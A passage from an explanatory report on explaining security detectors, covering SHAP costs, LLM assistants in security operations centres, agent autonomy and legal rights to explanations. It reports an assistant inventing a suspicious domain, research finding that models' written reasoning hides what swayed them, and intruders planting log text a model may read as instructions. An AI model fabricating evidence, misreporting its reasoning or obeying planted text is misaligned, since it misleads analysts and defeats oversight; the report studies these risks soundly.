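SHAP averages an input's effect over every subset of the other inputs. *HCL-MTSAD* (2024) reports 51 sensors and actuators in SWaT, which have 2⁵¹ subsets, or about 2.3 quadrillion. At a millionth of a second per subset, one exact explanation would take about 71 years.

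In practice, software uses one of three shortcuts.

- *Sampling* tries a few thousand subsets and estimates the rest. The random error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving it takes four times as long.
- *TreeSHAP* gives exact values for models made of decision trees. The output at the end of a branch depends only on the inputs tested along that branch, so the software can work through the branches instead of the subsets.
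- *Grouping* treats several inputs as one. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, group readings by sensor, by moment or by stage of the process before they calculate anything. A plant with six stages has only 64 subsets of stages, but the explanation then names a stage and not a valve.

Measured times vary enormously.

| Explanation | Time for each | Number per second |
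|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP on a random forest | 0.14 seconds | 7 |
| SHAP on a 5G network detector | 0.03 seconds | About 30 |
| One minimal explanation on the same kind of detector | 0.001 to 0.002 seconds | 500 to 1,000 |
| TreeSHAP on XGBoost | 0.0003 seconds | 3,400 |

The TreeSHAP figures are from Tolay, who explained 5,000 decisions by each model. The random forest took 701 seconds and XGBoost took 1.5, probably because random forests tend to have much deeper trees. But XGBoost's explanations were less stable. Its list of top inputs changed more often than the random forest's after tiny changes to the traffic that left the verdict the same.

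*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports how long it takes to find minimal explanations for intrusion alerts. A *minimal explanation* is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the verdict whatever the other inputs are. Leaving any input out of the set would break that guarantee. Finding one minimal explanation is quick, but finding all of them took up to nine seconds per alert on one dataset and about 17 hours on average for a single type of attack on another.

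These times are too long for explaining every connection. The detector in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) can check between 27,000 and 117,000 connections a second on one processor core. Explaining even 27,000 connections a second, at 0.03 seconds each, would take about 810 cores.

Explaining only the alerts takes little computing time. The supercomputing centre in Illinois received up to 134,000 alerts a day. Even at 0.14 seconds each, one computer could explain them all in a little over five hours, whereas analysts who spent five minutes on each would need more than 11,000 hours. A burst of 10,000 alerts would take that computer 23 minutes, but most of them would probably have the same cause, so the SOC could group them and explain one.

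Deadlines are tighter in a plant. SWaT records a reading from every component once a second, so software that explains every reading falls behind if each explanation takes longer than a second. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that *ShaTS* ran faster than the standard SHAP software and met the plant's real-time requirements. A protective relay on a power line may have only a few hundredths of a second to disconnect a fault, which is too short for most of these methods, but the relay can act first and the software can explain the action to an operator afterwards.

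Some detectors need no separate step to explain their alerts. *XION* (2026) learns which features of network traffic normally depend on each other and scores how badly new traffic breaks those dependencies. The same scores raise the alert and show the analyst which dependencies broke. Ranking sensors by reconstruction error also adds almost no computation, because the detector already calculates those errors to find anomalies.

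### What the choice costs in money

Interpretable models can take more skilled work to build. *Stop comparing spells*, a paper on medical statistics, argues that black boxes are faster to develop because they automate work people would otherwise do. It also argues that their apparent advantage often reflects too little investment in interpretable alternatives. At a waterworks, that investment would include the time an engineer spends choosing meaningful inputs and maintaining the rules.

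Vendors may not want to make an interpretable detector. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers switched to a simple model they could read. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It is about as accurate as three rules based on age and past crimes. A utility might therefore have to build an interpretable detector itself or pay a contractor to do it.

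Running costs depend mostly on staff time and on what happens to the plant while staff diagnose an alarm. Suppose a utility suffers ten attacks a year and loses 500,000 for each one it misses. An opaque detector catches 96 percent of attacks, and staff then need 60 minutes to find the cause. An interpretable detector catches 94 percent, but staff need only 20 minutes. Each minute of diagnosis costs 2,000 in lost production.

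| | Opaque | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 0.4 × 500,000 = 200,000 | 0.6 × 500,000 = 300,000 |
| Diagnosis | 9.6 × 60 × 2,000 = 1,152,000 | 9.4 × 20 × 2,000 = 376,000 |
| Total per year | 1,352,000 | 676,000 |

The interpretable detector misses more attacks but costs half as much. The utility could spend up to 676,000 a year building and maintaining it without losing money by choosing it. The opaque detector would be cheaper if a minute of diagnosis cost less than about 258, or if each missed attack cost more than 3.88 million, which is quite possible where an attack could injure people or destroy equipment.

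The result depends heavily on the time saved. At 2,000 a minute, the interpretable detector would break even if it cut diagnosis from 60 minutes to just under 56, a much smaller saving than 40 minutes. An opaque detector with good post-hoc explanations could also be the better choice if the explanations brought diagnosis below about 25 minutes. No study cited so far has measured how long operators take to diagnose a real attack with and without explanations, so a utility would have to measure this in exercises.

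By contrast, the difference in detection would be almost impossible to notice. At ten attacks a year, a detection rate two percentage points lower means one extra missed attack every five years.

The example also leaves out false alarms, which could change the result more than any factor it includes. If 20 false alarms a year stopped production during diagnosis, they would add 2.4 million to the cost of the opaque detector and 0.8 million to the cost of the interpretable one. Halving the number of false alarms might be worth more than either detector's advantage in catching attacks.

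*Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that adjusting the alert threshold with the help of explanations cut false positives from 18 to 6 percent. A reduction that large would easily pay for the computing. But the researchers did not compare this with adjusting the threshold without explanations, or measure whether the new threshold made the detector miss more attacks.

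### Ways to ease the conflict

The simplest way to reduce the work of generating explanations is to explain only the alerts that someone will read. In the earlier example of a network with a million events and about 1,010 alerts a day, that would avoid 99.9 percent of the work. But a missed attack raises no alert, so it would never get an explanation.

Tolay tested rules for choosing which decisions to explain, which were meant to cover missed attacks as well. On test data that was half attacks, rules that covered about 90 percent of the missed attacks saved 28 to 32 percent of the computing, and rules that covered about 95 percent saved 15 to 23 percent. These savings are modest, and with XGBoost there is little computing to save. A utility could instead store each decision's inputs and model version, and compute an explanation only when an investigator asks for one. Storing these records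 costs money too, but they also help with audits.

A second option, close to what the practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues wanted, is to let an interpretable model handle the attacks it recognises and use an opaque one as a backup. Suppose the backup catches half of the 6 percent of attacks that the interpretable detector misses. The utility's annual cost would fall from 676,000 to 562,000:

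- Missed attacks: 0.3 × 500,000 = 150,000
- Diagnosis: (9.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 60) × 2,000 = 412,000

That saves 114,000, but if one false alarm from the backup stopped production for 60 minutes, it would cost 120,000. The backup should therefore prompt a check instead of stopping the plant. It is also worthless if both models miss the same attacks, which a utility can find out by testing them together.

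Engineers can gradually move work from the opaque backup model to the rules. When the model finds a real attack that the rules missed, they can work out what distinguished the attack and write a new rule. Rudin likewise sees a role for opaque models in exploring data and showing what accuracy is achievable.

The third option is to build physical knowledge into the model. Engineers could train a neural network for a water tank under the constraint that its flood-risk score never falls when the level rises. An operator would then know that lowering the level can't raise the score. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that a SHAP attribution can't guarantee this. The rest of the network could remain opaque. But a wrong constraint would do harm. The same constraint would be wrong for a score of danger in general, which should also rise when the tank is nearly empty, because that can damage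 the pump.

Detectors can also use physical laws. The earlier rule that compares a tank's inflow with its valve's reported position relies on the conservation of water and needs little computation. Most camera images have no similar law to check against, and network traffic follows protocols but no conservation law. A skilled intruder could falsify the level, flow and valve position so that they agree. The check would then pass unless at least one reading came from an instrument the intruder couldn't reach.

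## Explanations written by language models, and actions taken without waiting for a human

Most explanation methods produce scores, rankings or charts that an operator then has to interpret. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write an explanation in ordinary sentences and suggest what to do next. For the water tank with the forced valve, an assistant built on such a model might work like this:

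1. Software collects the alarm, the detector's feature attributions, the plant's asset list and recent threat reports, and puts them in a prompt.
2. The model may request more, such as a search of the network records for commands to the valve. The software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt.
3. The model writes a summary and a list of suggested steps. It produces the text a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of everything before it.

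The prompt can include the asset list and the tank's dimensions, so the assistant could supply much of the local knowledge that a ranked list of sensors lacks. But the third step doesn't include checking each sentence against the prompt. Developers also usually build in some randomness, as CISA and its partners point out, so two operators who ask about the same alarm may get different explanations.

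### What would make the account true

Suppose the assistant writes three sentences about the tank. They look alike, but they make different kinds of claim.

| Sentence | What it offers | What would make it true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The detector reacted mainly to the level sensor." | A paraphrase of another model's evidence | The attribution ranks the level sensor first, and the attribution is faithful to the detector | Read the original attribution, and test its faithfulness separately |
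| "An intruder has forced the inlet valve open." | A fresh judgement | The valve is open, and an intruder opened it | Look at the valve and the record of commands |
| "I concluded this because the level is rising." | A report of the assistant's own reasoning | The rising level is what led the model to that conclusion | Change the level data and run the assistant again |

Any of these sentences can be true when the others are false. For example, the assistant might be right that there was an intruder but have concluded this only because a threat report in the prompt described a similar attack. That wouldn't matter much to the operator who has to close the valve tonight, but it would matter to the engineer deciding whether to rely on the assistant next time, when the threat report may be irrelevant.

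A paraphrase also repeats any error in its source. If SHAP picks the wrong sensor, an accurate summary of its output will name that sensor too, and confident prose may make the mistake harder to notice than a bar chart would.

### PAIEL

*PAIEL* describes an assistant for industrial networks, which Kaneko, Okada and colleagues at Panasonic presented at a workshop in February 2026. The assistant explains single packets sent over BACnet, a building automation protocol, and DNP3, a protocol that power companies use. These packets consist largely of codes that few analysts know by heart.

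PAIEL reads the codes that identify the requested operation and looks them up in a database built from the protocol's specification. It also searches the specification for related passages, then gives the results and the packet to an LLM. In one example, a packet asked a device to write the value 12 to a file. Given only the packet, the LLM wrote that the data was 12 bytes long. With the specification, it correctly described 12 as the content to be written, which an analyst who suspected tampering would need to know.

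The researchers used another LLM to judge what share of each explanation's statements were supported by the supplied documents. PAIEL averaged 0.88 on BACnet packets, compared with 0.84 for a version that only searched the documents. This measure, which they call faithfulness, tests whether the text matches the specification but not whether it matches what a detector computed.

Seven SOC analysts with expertise in industrial systems then compared PAIEL with the same LLM working without the specification, rating each from 1 to 5.

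| Item | LLM alone | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Speed of understanding | 3.86 | 4.57 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Readability | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Telling normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

The analysts clearly preferred PAIEL, except for the task closest to a security decision. The gap in the last row is equivalent to one analyst giving one point less, so it is best treated as no difference. A specification can show that a packet writes a value to a file, but not whether the sender had permission to write it. The study collected the analysts' opinions and did not measure their speed or accuracy.

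### What analysts do with an assistant

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security company, sent to GPT-4 in the ten months from May 2023 to March 2024. The average was about seven queries per analyst per month, though a few analysts sent most of them. The analysts mainly asked the model to explain commands and other raw data or to improve their writing, and most conversations lasted one to three turns. *AI cybersecurity study*, an article by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that the analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

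But this assistant could hardly have made decisions for the analysts, because it had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and the rules barred them from giving it confidential data. Analysts with a better-connected assistant might well ask it for verdicts. The researchers also analysed what people asked but did not assess whether the answers were right.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners, found that most valued LLMs for repetitive work such as reporting and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

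The most informative recent trial gave analysts an assistant that offered verdicts. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in a university's security operations center for 14 months. The students handled alerts alongside the other analysts and built an assistant that looked up suspicious addresses, found the machine and its owner, and drafted a report. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026.

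| What the assistant produced | Alerts on which analysts kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| The recommended action, including "do nothing" | 74 of 108 (69%) |

The analysts often accepted the assistant's account of the evidence but rejected its judgement. It marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 had the same cause, a kind of connection that students commonly set up on their own devices. Experienced analysts there knew this, but it wasn't in any database the assistant could search.

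In one report, the assistant wrongly described malware as being on a university computer, when the alert had mentioned the malware only as background. In another, it invented a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The domain looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered the mistake only by asking where the domain had come from. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) also warns that automatically generated alert reports often contain inaccurate information.

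The analysts used the assistant on only three alerts in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. The LLM could not have faked these screenshots because it could write only text. Use then grew, and in the last four weeks the assistant handled almost half of the SOC's alerts, although a new report layout may have contributed to the increase.

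The analysts mostly wanted evidence such as screenshots, which support a claim but don't explain how the model reached its verdict. They asked for raw evidence on six alerts and for an explanation on only one. A screenshot of a reputation database lets an analyst check a paraphrase in seconds, but it doesn't show whether a clean reputation outweighs a suspicious packet. Five of the seven outright disagreements about verdicts were over that question.

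Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long alerts took before they had the assistant. No one independently checked the assistant's verdicts. It called 38 alerts harmless and the analysts took no action on any of them, so if one was a real attack, the study would have counted the mistake as agreement.

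### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

One of the analysts wanted "to see the pathway" the assistant took to its conclusion. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. This text may not be an accurate record of why the model answered as it did.

Recent research gives reasons to doubt that a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Experimenters often slip a hint into a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises this work, which finds that models often justify an answer without acknowledging what swayed it. In one study, models trained to reason at length mentioned the hint in less than 20 percent of the cases where they had used it, though such models still give more faithful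 accounts than other models do. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, which is that a model can make an error in its written steps and then give the right answer without correcting the error in the text.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They stopped the model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both began by mentioning a possible mistake. The first made no difference to the probability of the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Other LLMs that were given the reasoning were only partly able to identify the important steps. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so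 the figures may not apply to the larger models that a SOC might buy.

For many questions, the models in that study were already likely to give the right answer before they wrote the first step. Letting one model reason at length raised the share of these questions from 24 to 61 percent. The steps may then do little to produce the answer, even if they look sensible.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. If this holds for security alerts, a model's stated reasons will be least reliable in the ambiguous cases where an analyst most wants them. The link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers was weaker and varied between models.

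Some researchers think hint experiments make models look worse than they are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may leave out an influential cue because its account is incomplete rather than unfaithful. The distinction is fair, but an incomplete account can do just as much harm in a SOC. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that attackers' traffic may carry harmless-sounding labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan". An assistant might dismiss an alert because of such a label but cite only the address's clean reputation in its explanation. The analyst would then miss the attack, even though everything the assistant wrote could be true.

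*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as that explanation implies. Suppose an engineer runs the tank alarm through an assistant 50 times, and 45 times it attributes the alarm to an intruder, always citing the rising level. The engineer then replaces the level data with a steady reading, and the assistant still attributes the alarm to an intruder 44 times, so the rising level can't have been the main reason. A utility could run this test before buying an assistant or after an incident, but an operator would have no time for it during an attack.

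### When the action comes first

An assistant that can search logs can also act if its owner lets it. Suppose an agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own) detects an unfamiliar laptop sending commands to the inlet valve at 2 a.m. and disconnects that part of the network four seconds later. An operator would need perhaps two minutes to read an explanation and decide whether to approve the disconnection. Because the agent acts before then, its explanation can only help staff afterwards, when they judge whether the agent was right, find out what the intruder changed and reconnect the network safely.

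**Approval in advance** keeps that decision with a person. The agent proposes to disconnect the segment and waits. This is the only arrangement in which an explanation of the specific case can stop a mistake before it happens. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC that works roughly this way. An assistant handles alerts from office and industrial equipment, and analysts can approve its work or escalate the alert. But waiting gives an intruder time, and approval may become a formality, partly because of automation bias. Participants in *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) were also willing to accept outputs even when they were less accurate, if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

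**Pre-authorised limits** let people decide before an incident what the agent may do without asking. A utility might let the agent disconnect any office computer for up to 30 minutes, but never a controller. The manager who signs that rule needs reasons for the rule, such as test results and the consequences of a false alarm, rather than reasons for a particular alert. The software around the model has to enforce the limit. A limit written only in the prompt could fail, because an intruder could plant text in a log that the model then reads as an instruction. The university's assistant had a very strict limit of this kind. It could call only a fixed set of functions, none of which could change anything, so a bad investigation could waste time but do no other direct harm.

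**Reversible actions** do less harm when they are wrong. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically but have a person sign off on payments. This division is sensible because staff can reconnect a computer in minutes but may never recover a payment. In a plant, though, an action can be reversible on the network and still do lasting physical harm. If disconnecting the segment hides the tank's level from the operator for 40 minutes, reconnecting it won't restore any water lost in that time. The utility should therefore judge reversibility by what happens to the plant while the connection is down.

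**Complete logs** are necessary for the other three arrangements, though they prevent nothing by themselves. Without a log, nobody can tell whether the agent stayed within its limits, how to undo its actions, or what information a person saw before approving an action.

A log differs from an explanation in that it records what happened rather than why. The log for the inlet valve might show the alarm at 2:00:00, the agent's search of the network records at 2:00:02 and the disconnection at 2:00:04, along with the data, the model version and the search results. Even a complete log might not show which result was decisive. Without a log, though, nobody could test the agent's explanation, however persuasive it was.

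Investigators can catch some false explanations by comparing them with the agent's log. If the agent's stated reason for acting is that the laptop had sent valve commands, but no search result in the log contains such commands, the explanation is wrong or the agent invented its evidence. Banstola and colleagues kept every search and raw response so that an analyst could trace a statement to its source.

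The log should also include any reasoning the model wrote at the time. This record proves only that the model wrote those words, but it is better than an explanation requested later. By then, the model would be reading the log and producing a plausible account of it, as an outside consultant would. That account may help staff understand the incident, but they should label it as a reconstruction.

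CISA and its partners acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulations require one. The log also has to be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can edit it.

### Faster attacks and slow plants

Recent warnings strengthen the case for letting software respond without waiting for a human. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency warned on 24 November that AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and able to work on a larger scale. On 5 December, the FBI described a shift towards largely automated attacks, which had targeted organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. It listed signs of an AI agent, including quick changes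 to failed requests and immediate use of newly discovered passwords. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including at infrastructure organisations.

An analyst who takes five minutes over each alert can't keep up with an attacker who creates accounts within seconds. But the same warnings also contain reasons for restraint. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so fixing those weaknesses would reduce the need for a rapid response. The FBI listed internet addresses that attackers had used but advised organisations to investigate them before blocking any, because a cloud provider may since have reassigned an address to a harmless customer. An agent that immediately blocked the whole list might cut off a supplier.

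The joint guidance by CISA and its partners is much more cautious about physical equipment. It warns against using LLMs for safety decisions and places them mainly in business networks, where they might analyse data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models are more typical near the machinery. However, the guidance lists autonomous defence of both office and industrial systems as a possible use of AI at the business level.

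These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attack usually spreads through a network faster than its physical effects develop. An intruder may move from an office computer to the plant's network in seconds, but the tank takes half an hour to overflow. A utility could let an agent cut the link between the two networks immediately, if tests had shown that the plant runs safely without it. An operator would then have time to check the valve and decide whether to close the supply, and an explanation could still improve that decision.

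Protective relays on power lines do not have that much time, but they follow fixed rules that engineers have tested in advance. An LLM would be too slow for that job, and its explanation would be harder to verify than the relay's settings.

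## Who may see an explanation of a security decision

A log, a shaded camera image or a list of suspicious readings can help someone check a security decision. It can also help someone get past the system next time. The case against publishing such material goes roughly like this:

1. Affected persons and the public need reasons to contest security decisions.
2. Detailed reasons can help attackers or expose information about other people.
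3. Full disclosure would give those reasons to everyone, including attackers.
4. Therefore, full disclosure to everyone can't be the rule.

The argument is sound, but it supports much less secrecy than institutions often want. A utility can't use it to justify telling a wrongly detained person nothing or withholding records from a judge.

The first premise is true, but people rarely need every detail. Two photographs and the time of a sighting can be enough to contest a face match.

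The second premise depends on whether an attacker could use the detail. A trespasser could easily use the ninety-second loitering limit on a utility's fence cameras. London's police publish the similarity score (0.64) at which their face recognition system raises an alert, but a wanted man who reads it still doesn't know what score his own face would get.

### Face matching in South Wales

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes in unusual detail who learns what about a facial recognition match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued over cameras that he said had scanned him on a shopping street and outside a defence exhibition.

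The police used software that measured each passing face and compared it with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score was high enough, an officer compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph. If the officer agreed with the match, nearby officers could speak to, search or arrest the person.

| Who | What they received |
|---|---|
| Passers-by | Social media posts before the event, and notices on police vans and about 100 metres from the cameras |
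| A person officers spoke to after a match | A postcard-sized notice about the technology |
| The officer reviewing the match | The two images |
| The police force | The manufacturer's general description of its training data, supplied only after Bridges sued |

The postcard was the same for everyone, so it provided transparency about the system but did not explain the match. The police kept camera footage and match reports for 31 days but deleted the images behind an alert within 24 hours, which left very little time for a person who wanted to compare the photographs.

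The police force itself lacked important information about the software. The court found that the force had breached its equality duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer withheld its training data, which it said was commercially sensitive, and an expert witness for Bridges couldn't assess the software without it. The court accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but held that the police still had to meet their own duty. The secrecy protected the manufacturer's business and had little to do with keeping information from criminals.

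A police officer tried to check for bias by reviewing 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. Of the alerts for women, 82 percent were false, compared with 66 percent for men. The officer saw no bias and noted that some of the women's false alerts matched two people with unusually generic features. The court replied that nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras.

The software produced 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women, but the risk for each sex depends on how many of each passed. If equal numbers had passed, men would have had the higher risk. If three men had passed for every woman, a woman's risk would have been about twice a man's. To protect privacy, the police immediately deleted the data of everyone who didn't match, so they couldn't work out which sex had the higher risk or check for discrimination. A separate test on faces whose sex and ethnicity the testers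 already knew would have avoided this problem.

The police also argued that a human check protected people from errors. The court did not think this was enough, partly because people make mistakes when they identify strangers. It declared the use of the system unlawful but did not give people a right to an explanation of their own match.

### London's rules in 2026

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court upheld a policy that London's Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. The policy allows live face recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations (including those for critical national infrastructure), and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. It also has criteria for watchlists and locations, which the South Wales rules lacked.

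One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, volunteers with young people affected by violence. In February 2024, the system matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

The family relationship suggests an obvious reason for the match, but it doesn't explain the threat of arrest. Only the officers could explain that, by telling Thompson what they saw when they compared the images, why they still doubted his identity, and what legal power they were relying on.

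A person may want the police to explain a stop even when the facial recognition match was correct. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven. The other 79 had little basis for claiming misidentification, but they might still want to know why the police had put them on that day's watchlist.

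The High Court's decision concerned the policy's limits on where, why and against whom police may use the cameras. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was expected at the time of the ruling.

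The public can learn a lot about how the system performs. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the place, date, watchlist size, alert threshold and results of each deployment. It records roughly 2,400 alerts between January and early September. The police confirmed 13 of these as false, or about 0.5 percent, compared with 72 percent in the South Wales sample. Because the police decide which alerts were false, an outside audit would make the figure more convincing.

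The record's "false alert rate" is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces the cameras scanned. At Cricklewood on 3 August, one of six alerts was false, but the recorded rate is 0.028 percent because the cameras scanned 3,500 faces. That rate is a fair measure of the risk to a passer-by. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were false, which was one in six, although a single deployment is too small a sample to estimate that share reliably.

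The record also doesn't fully explain what officers did. At Tooting on 26 March, all 15 alerts were correct. Two led to arrests, one to another outcome and 12 to "no action", which could mean that officers let those people walk past or that they stopped them and then let them go. A column for the number of people stopped would help the public judge how intrusive the system is without giving wanted people useful information.

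These rules may soon change. In November 2026, the Home Office announced plans for a specific law, independent bias tests and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the law would also cover other public bodies, which could include city authorities. The announcement doesn't mention a right for people the police stop to be told why.

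In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks how oversight will work in practice and whether the new body will have enough resources. In mid-November, the commissioner was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Gunshot detection separates the alert from the police action even more sharply, because the alert doesn't identify anyone. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a loud bang, and software estimates where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. When Chicago used the ShotSpotter system, the company's staff listened to the recording before alerting the police.

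An explanation of a gunshot alert might consist of the recording, the times the sound reached each sensor, and the reviewer's reasons for ruling out a firework. This could justify sending a patrol car to the corner, but the officer would need a reason specific to a man who happened to be standing there in order to search him.

Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and reported that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in about 9 percent of them. The other 91 percent were not necessarily false, since someone can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, without dropping a cartridge case that anyone finds. Poor records made it difficult to tell how often an alert had led to a stop.

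The inspector general also found that some officers had treated the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. No explanation of a single alert would have revealed this. A resident could therefore be searched partly because of noises on earlier nights. To contest the search, they would need the officer's written reasons and the area's alert history, while the acoustic analysis of any one noise would be almost irrelevant.

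Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024. The inspector general had published figures that both sides of the debate could argue about, but not the location of every microphone, which someone could have used to avoid or damage the microphones.

### The right to "meaningful information"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation made an automated decision about them, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

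In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her uncreditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court hearing the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

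The EU court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation has to explain its system even if the system is complex.

The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The court didn't set a test for faithfulness, so an organisation that used an unfaithful post-hoc explanation might not know that it was breaking the rule.

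The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how different personal data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote consider such counterfactual explanations a poor way to find errors in a decision. Their objection is somewhat weaker here because the same article lets people see their data. Suppose a gate at a power station automatically refuses to admit a contractor. Learning that a different face would have opened the gate wouldn't help her find the mistake, but seeing that the photograph on file shows someone else would.

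Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The court also ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

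This is a sensible way to resolve the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, because the organisation that benefits from secrecy doesn't make the final decision. But it can be slow. An Austrian court found in the woman's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the EU ruling.

The right has three limits that matter for security decisions.

**The right to an explanation may not apply if a person made the decision.** It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes an EU ruling that extended this to an automated step that plays a determining role in the final decision. The rule might therefore cover a camera's flags if a guard detains everyone flagged, but probably not if the guard looks at the footage and sometimes overrules the camera.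 Many security alerts work like the paper's example of software that selects people for fraud investigators to examine, which generally falls outside the rule.

**The decision may not involve personal data.** If a detector shuts down a pump because of an odd flow reading, the households that lose water have no claim to an explanation under this part of the GDPR. They have no claim under the AI Act either, because its right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure.

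**If the police made the decision**, a separate EU directive applies. It allows the use of biometric data to identify people only where strictly necessary. Its right of access doesn't include the logic behind a decision, and governments can restrict access to protect investigations. Britain has its own version of these rules. As quoted in the Bridges judgment, they require the police to keep a document explaining how they comply with data-protection principles and to show it to the regulator on request, but they don't require the police to give it to the person they stopped.

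### What an explanation can give away

An explanation can easily expose someone else, as Thompson's case shows. Telling him why the system had matched him meant revealing that his brother was on a police watchlist. If the match had been to a stranger, showing Thompson the photograph would have revealed that the police were looking for that stranger. But without seeing it, he could not have pointed out how he differed from the person in it. An independent reviewer could compare the two photographs for him, but he would have to trust the reviewer's conclusion.

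Explanations can also reveal information about the model. An explanation may show an outsider which details of an input mattered, whereas a verdict shows only which side of the threshold the input fell on. Someone who collects enough explanations may be able to imitate the model or predict what it will miss. Some explanations can also help an outsider work out whether a particular person's data was used to train the model.

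The more explanations a person can get, the more they can learn about a security system. A man who asks once why guards detained him learns about one event and may wait weeks for the answer. Someone with unlimited access to an automated explanation tool could learn far more in an afternoon. A city can therefore answer individual complaints in some detail without putting such a tool online.

Hiding explanations from the city's own staff can also weaken its defenses. Ahmad and colleagues warn that explanations may help attackers, but they also suggest that explanations may help guard against attempts to fool a model. For example, an engineer who sees that a camera reacted to a pattern on someone's shirt has a reason to investigate.

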